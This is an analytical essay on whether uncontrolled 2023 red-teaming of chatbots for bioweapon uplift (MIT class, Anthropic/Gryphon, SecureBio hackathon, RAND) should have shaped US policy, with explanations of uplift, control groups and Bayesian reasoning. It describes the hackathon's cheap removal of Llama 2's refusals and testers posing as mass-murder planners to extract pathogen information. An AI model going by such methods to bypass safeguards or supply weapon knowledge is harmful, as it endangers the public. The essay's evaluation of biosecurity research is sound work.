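# Whether early, uncontrolled tests of AI and biological weapons should have driven policy in 2023

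## The question and the ideas it depends on

In 2023 academics, AI companies and biosecurity consultants warned the United States government that chatbots could help people without scientific training get closer to making a pandemic weapon. They drew on tests from the same year: a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a company's work with outside experts, a hackathon, and a demonstration for the White House. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that, for the demonstration, the MIT researcher Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague took the unassembled ingredients to a meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the biochemist Rocco Casagrande arriving with a dozen test tubes in a small black box.

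None of these people had published a controlled comparison between chatbot users and people with only a search engine. The missing comparison is central to the dispute because a good deal of biology, including biology with dangerous uses, is already on the internet. Officials were meanwhile drafting an executive order on AI, and the version President Biden signed in October contained biosecurity provisions. The question is whether tests without such a comparison should have driven policy.

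Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for acting to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he wrote that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two to three years, and he wanted policy to aim at the technology of that later date. On the other side, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found it insufficient to establish how much risk freely downloadable models add to what older technology already allows. A reader could accept both positions, because Amodei made a forecast while Kapoor and colleagues assessed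 a body of evidence.

The main events fit into eleven months. On 28 February 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, spoke to a House committee about synthetic biology and AI (RAND, 2023). On 8 March he raised the design of biological weapons before a Senate committee, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). In June Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) published their account of the MIT class exercise, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Amodei testified on 25 July, and the next day Anthropic published a summary of its tests in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. On 25 January 2024 RAND announced the first published controlled results, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). OpenAI, the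 maker of ChatGPT, published a second controlled trial on 31 January.

### What a chatbot adds

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a computer program that produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied GPT-4 in March 2023, describes how developers usually make one. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text. Then they use people's judgements of its answers to adjust it to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Developers also train models to refuse some requests.

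This history matters for biosecurity in two ways. First, much of the biology that a model can reproduce has already been written down, so much of the model's value to a user comes from finding, combining and explaining it. Second, models make mistakes in fluent prose. OpenAI's testers found answers about weapons that looked persuasive but contained errors serious enough to delay or stop someone relying on them.

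A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than mainly on text. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The tests behind the 2023 warnings concerned chatbots, so officials could learn very little from them about design tools, which also came up in the debate over what to regulate.

The thing everyone wanted to know about chatbots was their *uplift*: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. It is a difference between two quantities:

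uplift = performance with the model − performance without it

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people complete a task with a chatbot's help. If 58 out of 100 comparable people complete it with a search engine, the uplift, or the chatbot's advantage over the search engine, is 2 percentage points. If only 10 do, the uplift is 50 points. You can't calculate the uplift from the chatbot result alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make the same point about weapons research in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, where they argue that measuring uplift takes more than observing that a model can produce harmful output.

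To get the second number, researchers need a *control group*, whose participants do the same task without the AI model. They compare it with a treatment group, which has the model, to measure the model's effect. Researchers normally assign people to the groups at random, since otherwise one group might have more able or motivated participants, whose ability could be mistaken for the model's effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND study, which gave some teams the internet and others the internet plus a model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which each participant worked alone under one of the same two conditions.

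An *uncontrolled exercise* is a test in which everyone uses the AI model and no comparison group works without it. The MIT class was one, and its students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it even harder to tell what the chatbots contributed. Such an exercise can still show that a model will produce a certain kind of answer, which is useful if nobody knew that before. It provides the result people get with the model, from which the result without it must be subtracted to measure the model's contribution.

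The absence of a comparison in 2023 was not quite total. OpenAI reported in its system card that testers had put a set of questions both to GPT-4 and to traditional search engines, and that GPT-4 had in some cases shortened the research by several hours. But the company published neither the number of questions nor the way it had measured the time. In the same month Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, reported that nobody had rigorously compared the speed of GPT-4 with that of other methods. One of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin of having tried to find out whether the system was much more dangerous than Google, and came away not very alarmed. Ten months later OpenAI's controlled trial found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. (The tasks were different and fairly short, so the two findings can both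 be true.)

Controlled studies also have limitations. A *null result* means that researchers found no statistically significant difference, or none large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. It does not prove that there is no difference. How much weight it deserves depends on *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a model doubled the success rate at some task from 10% to 20%, a trial with fifty people in each group would miss the difference about seven times in ten. OpenAI's trial had roughly fifty people per group before the company split them into experts and students, and OpenAI warned that the study could detect only very large effects. Comparisons have also become harder to control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now have AI built into them, so people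 in an "internet only" group may be getting help from a model anyway.

### From uplift to danger

*Marginal risk* is the risk to the public that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Even a well-measured uplift in people's scores on a task is not enough to determine it, because it also depends on how many people want to do harm and what stops them. A large uplift could add little risk if hardly anyone wants to do harm or if those who do would fail at some later step anyway, while a small one could matter a great deal if many people are trying and lack of information is what holds them back.

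OpenAI made a related point in its system card, which treated information as one of several ingredients, along with materials and laboratory equipment. Another is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing, such as the hands-on judgement that keeps a laboratory procedure from failing. History provides little evidence about which ingredient is scarce. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge has kept the number down.

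This uncertainty is why *synthesis screening* keeps coming up. Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. Most orders serve ordinary research, but some sequences could contribute to a toxin or a pathogen. In synthesis screening, suppliers check what is ordered and who is ordering it. Because they check a physical product, screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate. It can therefore reduce risk even if the true uplift from chatbots is zero. Transformer describes it as a "critical physical chokepoint" between designing a weapon and making one. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that experts had been recommending mandatory screening for nearly two decades, but that it had remained voluntary.

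### Three questions in one

People who argue about 2023 often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the exercises showed what people said they showed depends on the exact claim. "A chatbot will explain this to a student" can be tested without a control group, but "Chatbots make this easier than the internet does" needs one. "Chatbots will make this much easier in three years" needs evidence of a trend as well as a control group, and a comparison using the models of 2023 could not have settled it either way. Soice and colleagues called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" in the methods section, but concluded in the abstract that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. Critics object to the gap between that description and that conclusion.

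Several of the testers withheld details that they considered an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could cause harm if published. Anthropic kept most of the findings from its *red-teaming* (testing a system by acting as an adversary would) confidential but briefed officials in private. Amodei told the Senate that the officials had found the results "disquieting". They had seen more than the public has, so they may have been justified in being more confident, but outside scientists could not check the reasoning.

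Weak evidence doesn't settle whether it was right to act, given what people knew at the time. Governments often act on weak evidence, and sometimes they should, if the possible loss is very large and the precaution imposes little burden. A *policy window*, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide, can also close before anyone has finished a trial. It also matters that officials could have known about the gap in the evidence. In the same post that reported its red-teaming, Anthropic described the effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. In December 2023, five weeks after the order, Casagrande, who had carried the box into the White House, told a Senate forum that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande,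 PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). He added that red-teaming alone could not show that a language model was a better source than a search engine or even a library.

Whether acting in 2023 looks right now depends on what became of the measures and on what researchers have found since, which is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) found no significant difference in the main outcome of a laboratory trial with 153 novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Both studies used models older than those on sale at the end of 2026. Such findings are useful for deciding what to do next, but they are a poor guide to whether people in 2023 reasoned well,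 because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion and a sensible precaution can prove unnecessary.

### Why the measure matters

All three questions are easier to answer for one measure at a time. The order in the Federal Register (2023) had the government commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. It also set up a screening framework and required researchers on federal grants to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers who follow it. A third possible measure was to limit *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, change and run, and which cannot be recalled. The order required only a public consultation and a report to the President on those models.

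The costs are very far apart. A study takes money and some months of experts' time, and it produces the very evidence that critics said was missing, so it is hard to see what evidence one should demand before commissioning it. Screening burdens suppliers and their customers, but the case for it was older than chatbots and would survive if the MIT exercise had never happened. (It proved easy to undo all the same: *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* records that a new executive order countermanded the funding requirement in 2025.)

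A limit on open-weight models would have much greater downsides. Kapoor and colleagues credit these models with benefits to innovation, scientific research, competition and transparency, and a limit would put some of those benefits at risk for many users who have nothing to do with biology. But they also stress that a developer who has released a model's weights cannot take them back. Waiting for better evidence therefore has risks too.

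An *evidence threshold* is the strength of evidence required to justify a measure, and it should rise with the burden the measure imposes. As a rough rule, a measure that would prevent a loss a thousand times as large as its burden is worth taking if the chance that the danger is real exceeds one in a thousand. If the loss is only twice the burden, the chance has to exceed one in two. Nobody in 2023 could estimate these quantities with any confidence. But measures can be ranked by how much evidence they need without precise numbers, and a classroom exercise that justified commissioning a study could still be much too weak to justify restricting open-weight models.

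## The exercises of 2023 and what each one did

Most of the argument in 2023 drew on four exercises that were all called "red-teaming" but differed in method. In two of them, people used chatbots for about an hour. In another, biosecurity specialists questioned a company's model over six months. The fourth, at RAND, was a real comparison, but its researchers published some of the models' answers before they had the results.

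### An hour with a chatbot

The MIT exercise took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Students without a scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, and could question several chatbots and use search engines.

Soice and colleagues reported what the chatbots had produced by the end of the hour, which included four candidate pathogens, explanations of how to make them, and troubleshooting advice. Nobody did laboratory work or scored the answers. The abstract pools results across groups and chatbots, so a reader cannot tell how far any one group got, or whether a student using only one chatbot would have collected the whole list.

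In the methods section, the authors say that the exercise was qualitative and was not a rigorous, pre-registered experiment. (Researchers who pre-register an experiment publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data, so they can't later present the most striking result as the thing they were testing.) They also say that the chatbots of the time could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. The abstract includes neither caveat, and it predicts wide access even for people with little or no laboratory experience.

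The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because the prediction is about the future and depends on scientists first identifying an agent that could cause a pandemic. But a single classroom session provides no evidence of a trend, and it cannot show whether better answers could get the students past the steps where they would have failed. The exercise may also understate the risk, because the students had little time, while someone with a serious plan would have weeks and might get further.

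Soice and colleagues recommended that third parties test models before release, that developers remove harmful concepts from training data, and that suppliers screen all synthetic DNA in a way that others can verify. Esvelt, the senior author, co-founded the SecureDNA Foundation, a non-profit that provides such screening free. His interest isn't an ordinary commercial one, but readers of the recommendations should know that he helped design the exercise and had settled on a remedy before it began.

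Esvelt and Emily Soice, the first author of the MIT paper, also took part in the second exercise. In October, Gopal and colleagues (2023) published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...*, a preprint on whether such releases would put pandemic agents within many people's reach. The team was connected with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Esvelt co-founded. Soice led the hackathon described in the preprint, in which participants questioned two copies of Llama 2 side by side, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model. They pretended to be planning mass murder and said so openly in their questions. One copy was the ordinary model with Meta's safeguards. The other, which the team called "Spicy", had been modified so that it would no longer refuse.

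The ordinary copy refused most of the malicious requests. The modified copy gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain a particular pandemic virus, according to the abstract, which does not give a number for "some". The modification cost about $200, and the team spent roughly another $20 on training the model further on virology, which did not seem to improve performance.

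The hackathon's comparison was between two models, so it measured the effect of removing the safeguards. The evidence on that narrower point is good. If anyone can remove a model's refusals for $200 once its weights are public, the developer's safety training offers little protection against a person who wants them gone. In *Public Weights?*, a personal blog post, jefftk (2023), a SecureBio colleague of the authors, credits the paper with demonstrating this "pretty well", but objects that it also seems to be trying to show that current models already help people get the information they would need to cause a pandemic. The team could have found out whether a model is willing to answer by asking it. A hackathon makes sense only if one wants to know what people can do with the answers, and for that jefftk wanted a group without a chatbot. jefftk guessed that such a group would have done quite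 a bit worse, though a prediction market at the time put the chance of that at 17%.

The scoring makes the second claim even harder to assess. Esvelt outlined the possible routes to the virus and drew up a checklist for evaluating what participants had obtained, and several co-authors processed the chat logs. Where participants had failed to get a key piece of information, the researchers questioned the modified model themselves to see whether it could produce it. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model contains, but it measures what someone who already knows what to ask can get from the model, not what a novice can get in an hour. In the researchers' own tests, the modified model could guide a user along the easiest route in thirty minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore the wrong answers. Recognising them is most of the difficulty for a novice, and the participants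 lost considerable time to facts and citations that the model had made up.

Gopal and colleagues accepted that the information was already available in print and online. They argued that what matters is how easily people can get and understand it, since people use chatbots for things they could have looked up because a chatbot saves them from searching many pages and explains what they don't understand. Somebody who learns in an afternoon that a plan looks feasible may be more likely to try it. They also wrote that releasing the models of the time arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would.

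Many readers nonetheless took the paper as a claim about Llama 2, and the authors revised it. In the first version, they asked whether the spread of model weights would "help future malicious actors inflict mass death". In the revised abstract, they asked whether malicious actors could "leverage more capable future models". They also changed the conclusion to refer to the release of "future, more capable" models instead of "advanced" ones. One of the authors had told a critic online that they had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models. In another exchange, the authors agreed that, without a comparison group using only a search engine, nobody could infer from the paper that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts.

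The new wording describes the authors' beliefs more accurately, but the data support its conclusion less directly, because the participants had not used a future model. The hackathon supports the argument's premise that safeguards on public weights do not last. The other premise, that later models will be capable enough for this to be catastrophic, is a forecast the authors brought to the exercise.

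Their recommendation was much more demanding than those of the MIT paper. They wanted developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, to be liable for catastrophic damage that the model contributes to, whoever causes it. The rule would apply above a threshold of deaths or economic loss, with the law on nuclear power plants as the precedent. Developers would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. They proposed this because, as they read the European Union's draft AI law, liability would fall on the unknown person who had removed the safeguards, from whom nobody could expect to collect anything.

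The insurance scheme has some merit because, in principle, developers would pay according to the risk their models posed, and a developer whose model had no dangerous biological capability would pay little or nothing. But to set a price, an insurer would need an estimate of how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and the hackathon had not produced one.

### Six months of expert questions

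Experts from Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's consultancy, tested Anthropic's model. They had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity, so they could judge its answers themselves. Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours with such experts over six months. The testers used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools on Anthropic's public product. The results therefore describe what the underlying model could do, and a member of the public would have had a harder time getting the same answers.

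Anthropic published very little about the method, but Casagrande gave a fuller account in the December statement to the Senate forum. The team wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge, covering every stage of a weapons programme. They put each question to the model at least ten times, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary. The model often made mistakes or invented things, but it answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some of the critical ones accurately nearly every time. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged the model's help with common problems in that work to be at postdoctoral level.

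How worrying is "at least some of the time"? Anthropic pointed out that to do harm a person usually has to string together many accurate pieces of information. Suppose that a plan depends on twenty answers, and that the model gets each of them right nine times in ten. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. If the model gets each answer right 99 times in 100, the chance rises to about 82%. (This assumes that the errors are independent of one another and that the user never notices one. A trained biologist would catch some of them, which is a reason to expect experts to get more out of an unreliable model than novices do.) The numbers are made up, but they show how a model could be a poor guide in 2023 and a good one not long afterwards, without any dramatic change in the quality of single answers.

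Gryphon did look for signs of such a change. Working with the developers, the team tested versions of the models that simulated those available several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the study had come at an unusual moment. He thought that a year earlier the team would probably have judged the risk low, because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and that a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already exist.

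This is better evidence for a forecast than anything in the MIT paper or the hackathon, because Gryphon measured a change, while the other two inferred the future from what models could do at one time. But Gryphon compared models only with each other, and more accurate answers do not by themselves show that a user would do better with a model than with a search engine. The forecast also assumes that the models would keep improving, including on the questions they were still getting wrong. An outside scientist would want to know how fast they were improving before accepting a date two or three years away, but neither Anthropic nor Casagrande published the questions, the scores or the size of the improvement. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical review of the biorisk citations in a policy paper on open models, rated Anthropic's statements the best evidence cited, though it objected that nobody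 outside the company could see the data.

The published conclusions were more specific than the published evidence. Anthropic wrote that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone, and could let that person do things they otherwise could not. The company had not yet run the search-engine comparison, so both claims about uplift must have been the judgement of its experts, as was the assessment that the effects were small. The experts may well have been right, since they knew the literature and could tell better than most people which answers would have been hard to find elsewhere. But they were estimating what a novice could find online, and a control group is meant to test that kind of estimate.

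Anthropic's testers did not often get sophisticated, expert-level answers in most of the areas they studied, but in other areas they often did. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and the company expected that access to tools would make models more capable in biology. It also reported that changes in training had meaningfully reduced harmful answers, and that filters could make it harder to collect the long series of accurate answers that an attack would need. It had put both measures into its public model by the time of the post.

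Anthropic's recommendations were mostly about testing. It asked developers to do more of this work urgently, to share safeguards with one another and with selected government agencies, and to support new, impartial organisations that could run national security tests. Five days earlier it had joined a set of commitments at the White House that included internal and external testing for biosecurity risks. It also warned that bad actors might adapt openly available models to get what they wanted. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so a policy that demanded expert testing and was wary of open weights would have suited it better than it suited some competitors. But the company also admitted in the post, apparently against its commercial interest, that its own product could help with biological weapons if it had no safeguards.

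### Plans on paper

RAND's study was the only one of the four with a comparison group that had no chatbot. Mouton and colleagues asked twelve teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper. Each team played one of four fictional groups: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The study used two models, which the researchers did not name. They assigned the teams at random.

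RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one who knew language models. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks, so a full team had up to 240 hours of combined work, compared with three or four for a group in the MIT class. RAND also set up three extra teams, all with access to a language model, to see whether people with different backgrounds would get more out of it. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third knew language models very well but had no biological or operational experience.

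Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether it was feasible biologically and on whether it was feasible as an operation. The researchers combined the two into a score for viability, using the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. The formula makes it harder for a plan to score well when one part is hopeless, as when good logistics are paired with impossible biology, which makes sense because an attack would need both parts to work.

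The design had weaknesses, some of which Mouton and colleagues acknowledged. Only four teams worked without a model, and the researchers thought that differences in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. The rules limited teams to English sources and banned printed material and the dark web. The ban on print may have helped the teams with a model, if its training data included textbooks the other teams were not allowed to use. Still, the study tried to measure the right thing, and its participants had time to make and correct mistakes.

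The trouble was that RAND published extracts from what the models had written before the scores were ready. Its preliminary report came out on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the executive order, and described the design of the study. The extracts came from two of the fictional scenarios and covered the practicalities of an attack and the factors that would affect the number of deaths. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which preserves part of RAND's web page, the models had not produced explicit instructions for making a weapon but had produced guidance that could help somebody plan an attack. RAND said on its page that the operational impact was a subject for future research. In a newsletter that month, RAND again called the study preliminary and said it remained to be seen whether existing models posed a new level of threat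 beyond the harmful information already online.

These were clear warnings, but the preliminary report in October gave readers the models' alarming answers and no results from the control group, whose members had made their plans without a model. The report therefore provided about as much evidence as an uncontrolled exercise.

One technology news site reported that, according to RAND, AI might make it significantly easier for terrorists to develop cheap biological weapons, and that with guidance from AI such a weapon cost as little as $100,000. Mouton and colleagues use that figure for the marginal cost to a university laboratory of recreating a dangerous virus, which had nothing to do with AI. The article also said the MIT students had designed a deadly pathogen in an hour, when the chatbots had only suggested candidates and explained how people make them. RAND can't be blamed for a careless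 article, but it had released striking quotations when it had no finding to report alongside them.

In December, Casagrande, whose company had collaborated on the study, told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, though not the scientific side. He cautioned that there had been few teams. But the final report, published seven weeks later, found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans.

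### Shared people and money

The four exercises were not independent. Esvelt and Soice worked on both the MIT class and the hackathon. Esvelt, who according to *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* had warned about synthetic biology for years, also helped prepare the White House demonstration. Gryphon questioned Anthropic's model and then collaborated with RAND. In the autumn of 2023, RAND's head, Matheny, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had a say in choosing the company's board. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, paid for the hackathon and had given RAND about $15 million.

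These connections are unsurprising in a small field. Few people know enough about both pandemics and language models to run such tests, and few funders cared about the subject before 2023. The connections do not show that anyone's results were wrong, and RAND eventually published a null result, which did not support the more alarming view. But they do reduce how much the exercises add to one another as evidence. Gopal and colleagues cited both the MIT paper and RAND's preliminary report. Someone who counted all three as separate confirmations would have been counting a class of about ten people, a hackathon with some of the same organisers, and a study that did not yet have a result.

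| | MIT class | Anthropic and Gryphon | RAND, preliminary report | SecureBio hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | June 2023 | July 2023 | 16 October 2023 | October 2023, then revised |
| **Participants** | Three groups of three or four students without scientific training | Biosecurity experts | Twelve teams of three, plus three additional teams | Hackathon participants posing as attackers |
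| **Task** | Find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic | Probe the model's knowledge of every stage of a weapons programme | Write a plan for an attack in a fictional scenario | Find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus |
| **Time** | One hour | More than 150 hours over six months | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | One hour, according to jefftk |
| **Tools** | Several chatbots and search engines | Anthropic's model, without its public monitoring | The internet, with or without one of two models | An ordinary and a modified copy of Llama 2 |
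| **Scoring** | None; a qualitative description | Several dozen questions, each asked at least ten times; scores unpublished | Eight experts, on scales from 1 to 9; no scores yet in October | A checklist of key information, with further tests by the researchers |
| **Comparison** | None | Earlier versions of the models | Teams with only the internet; no results yet in October | The two copies of the model with each other |
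| **Stated result** | Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists identify them | Effects "likely small today" but growing | Models can produce text that could help with planning | The modified copy gave some participants nearly all the key information |
| **Stated limits** | Not a rigorous experiment; chatbots could not yet take a non-expert the whole way | Comparison with a search engine still to come | Added threat beyond online information unknown | Information available elsewhere; the main concern is future models |
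| **Recommendations** | Outside testing, filtered training data, DNA screening | More testing, shared safeguards, independent testers | Further research | Liability and compulsory insurance for developers who release weights |

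## What an exercise without a comparison group can show

In early November 2023, days after Biden signed the executive order, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*. The blogger asked what evidence would be needed to justify banning powerful open-weight models because of the danger of biological weapons, and proposed two tests.

1a3orn described two tests. Under the principle of substitution, there should be evidence that a model provides, or will provide, information that people can't easily get in some other way. For example, there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder when people can read about it in an encyclopedia. Under the blocker principle, there should be evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn compared this with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium,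 so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

A control group tests whether other sources could substitute for the AI. It reveals much less about what stops would-be attackers, because a trial in which people write plans or answer questions ends before most of the points where they might get stuck.

In 1a3orn's illustration of the blocker principle, missing knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty and something else makes up the other 99.9%, so a model can remove only the 0.1%. This treats difficulty as a total amount of work. The result is different if an attack is a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose that one would-be attacker in ten can work out what to do, and that one in fifty of those can then do the laboratory work, so that one in 500 gets through both steps. If a model raises the one in ten to five in ten, one in 100 gets through. That is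 five times as many, even though the laboratory work is still by far the harder step. This assumes that the newly informed people are as good in the laboratory as the others. If nearly everyone with the laboratory skills already had the knowledge, the model would add very little. The model's effect therefore depends on how many people lack only the information, and the exercises of 2023 provide no estimate of that.

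*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for measuring dangerous knowledge in AI models, gives some reasons to care about knowledge even if materials or equipment are the main bottleneck. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the other bottlenecks, and some knowledge helps people get past them. Knowing about more dangerous threats may also raise expected harm, even if other obstacles remain. These arguments are reasonable but are not measurements, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) noted that the evidence of the time included no detailed model or data showing how better access to information raises risk across the whole chain from planning to release.

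### Following the citations

1a3orn sampled the evidence by looking up all the citations on biological risk in one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that some models likely to appear in the near future may be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Its reasons included biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

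Some citations led to background material, such as two papers on language models connected to chemistry tools, and others to statements by AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's system card as showing that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The only matching passage 1a3orn could find concerned compounds that were publicly available online, which if anything suggests that the model added little to what was already there. Seger and colleagues also quoted Anthropic's judgement about uplift, including its admission that the effect was probably small at the time. 1a3orn counted this as more than zero evidence.

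That left two papers by academics. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) described how language models and biological design tools might each contribute to misuse. Sandbrink did no experiments, called the risks largely speculative, and left open whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching dangerous topics. To show that models could already help people plan, Sandbrink cited the MIT class exercise, which Soice and colleagues described in the other paper. In a version revised after the executive order, Sandbrink noted that the exercise had no group looking for the same information on the internet.

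The policy paper also cited a statement from a meeting on AI and biosecurity, and that statement cited the MIT class too. Three different references therefore led back to the same hour-long exercise, in which students used chatbots.

The policy paper by Seger and colleagues left out caveats that its sources had stated. Soice and colleagues had admitted in their methods section that their exercise was not a rigorous experiment, and Sandbrink had called the comparison with search engines an open question. Seger and colleagues wrote that models "may therefore reduce the human expertise" needed for dangerous research, but readers had to open the cited papers to learn how little evidence supported this claim. One of the policy paper's co-authors later accepted, in the comments under 1a3orn's post, that there was valid criticism of the biological literature it cited and of how strongly it had made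 its case.

But 1a3orn also overstated the case by describing the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Seger and colleagues recommended risk assessments before release, alternatives such as staged release, and government enforcement where the stakes are high enough. These measures could amount to a ban on releasing some future models, but Seger and colleagues didn't propose one for the models of 2023. Their worries about cyberattacks and disinformation also don't depend on the MIT class, and 1a3orn didn't check the citations supporting them.

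### How far an alarming result should move a belief

The cost of a missing control group is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative and come from no study.

Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a chatbot helps novices a lot and an 80% chance that it adds nothing to the internet. (In reality it could also help a little.) An uncontrolled exercise then produces alarming output. If the chatbot helps a lot, alarming output is 95% likely. If it adds nothing, alarming output is still 85% likely, because the chatbot can repeat alarming things that are already online. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the chatbot helps a lot:

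(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%

So the exercise has raised the probability by only two percentage points. Now suppose that researchers run a controlled trial instead and find a significant difference. This result is 80% likely if the effect is real (the trial's statistical power) and 5% likely if it isn't:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

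The trial is so much more informative because its result would be surprising if the chatbot added nothing. Alarming output would hardly be surprising in either case. The same method works for other results:

| Evidence | Likelihood if the chatbot helps a lot | Likelihood if it adds nothing | Probability that it helps a lot, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarming exercise | 95% | 85% | 22% |
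| Three independent alarming exercises | 86% | 61% | 26% |
| One exercise with no alarming output | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Significant difference in a trial with 80% power | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Null result in a trial with 80% power | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Null result in a trial with 30% power | 70% | 95% | 16% |

It would take about 25 independent alarming exercises to match the evidence from the one positive trial. The exercises of 2023 were few and involved some of the same people, and citing the same exercise repeatedly adds no evidence.

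The 85% may be too high. The blogger 1a3orn thought that most of the alarming material in the MIT paper was extremely easy to find online, but reached this view after "a handful of Google searches", already knowing from the paper what to look for. A novice starting from nothing might do much worse. If a chatbot that adds nothing had only a 40% chance of producing alarming output, the exercise would raise the probability from 20% to 37%, a meaningful increase. Choosing between 85% and 40% requires knowing what novices can find without a chatbot, which a control group would measure.

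An exercise that produces nothing alarming, however, can be quite informative. In the example, it lowers the probability from 20% to 8%, a much bigger change than the alarming result caused. This is because uplift is performance with the model minus performance without it, so it can't be larger than performance with the model. If only 3% of novices can do a task with a chatbot's help, the uplift for people like them is at most 3 percentage points, even if there was no control group. Researchers could therefore use uncontrolled exercises as a cheap way to screen for danger, following up alarming results with a controlled trial and perhaps skipping the trial when participants clearly fail.

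1a3orn wrote that, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, nothing in the chain of citations could have led to the conclusion that open models were fine. This is a little too harsh on the MIT class, because the students could have found nothing, although the chance of that was only 13% with the numbers above.

### What needs no control group

Testing a claim about the model alone, such as "This model refuses dangerous requests," doesn't require a comparison with people who lack the model. A single dangerous answer refutes that claim, and the hackathon participants got many from the modified copy of Llama 2. It doesn't matter whether the same answers are in a library, because the claim was only that the model would refuse.

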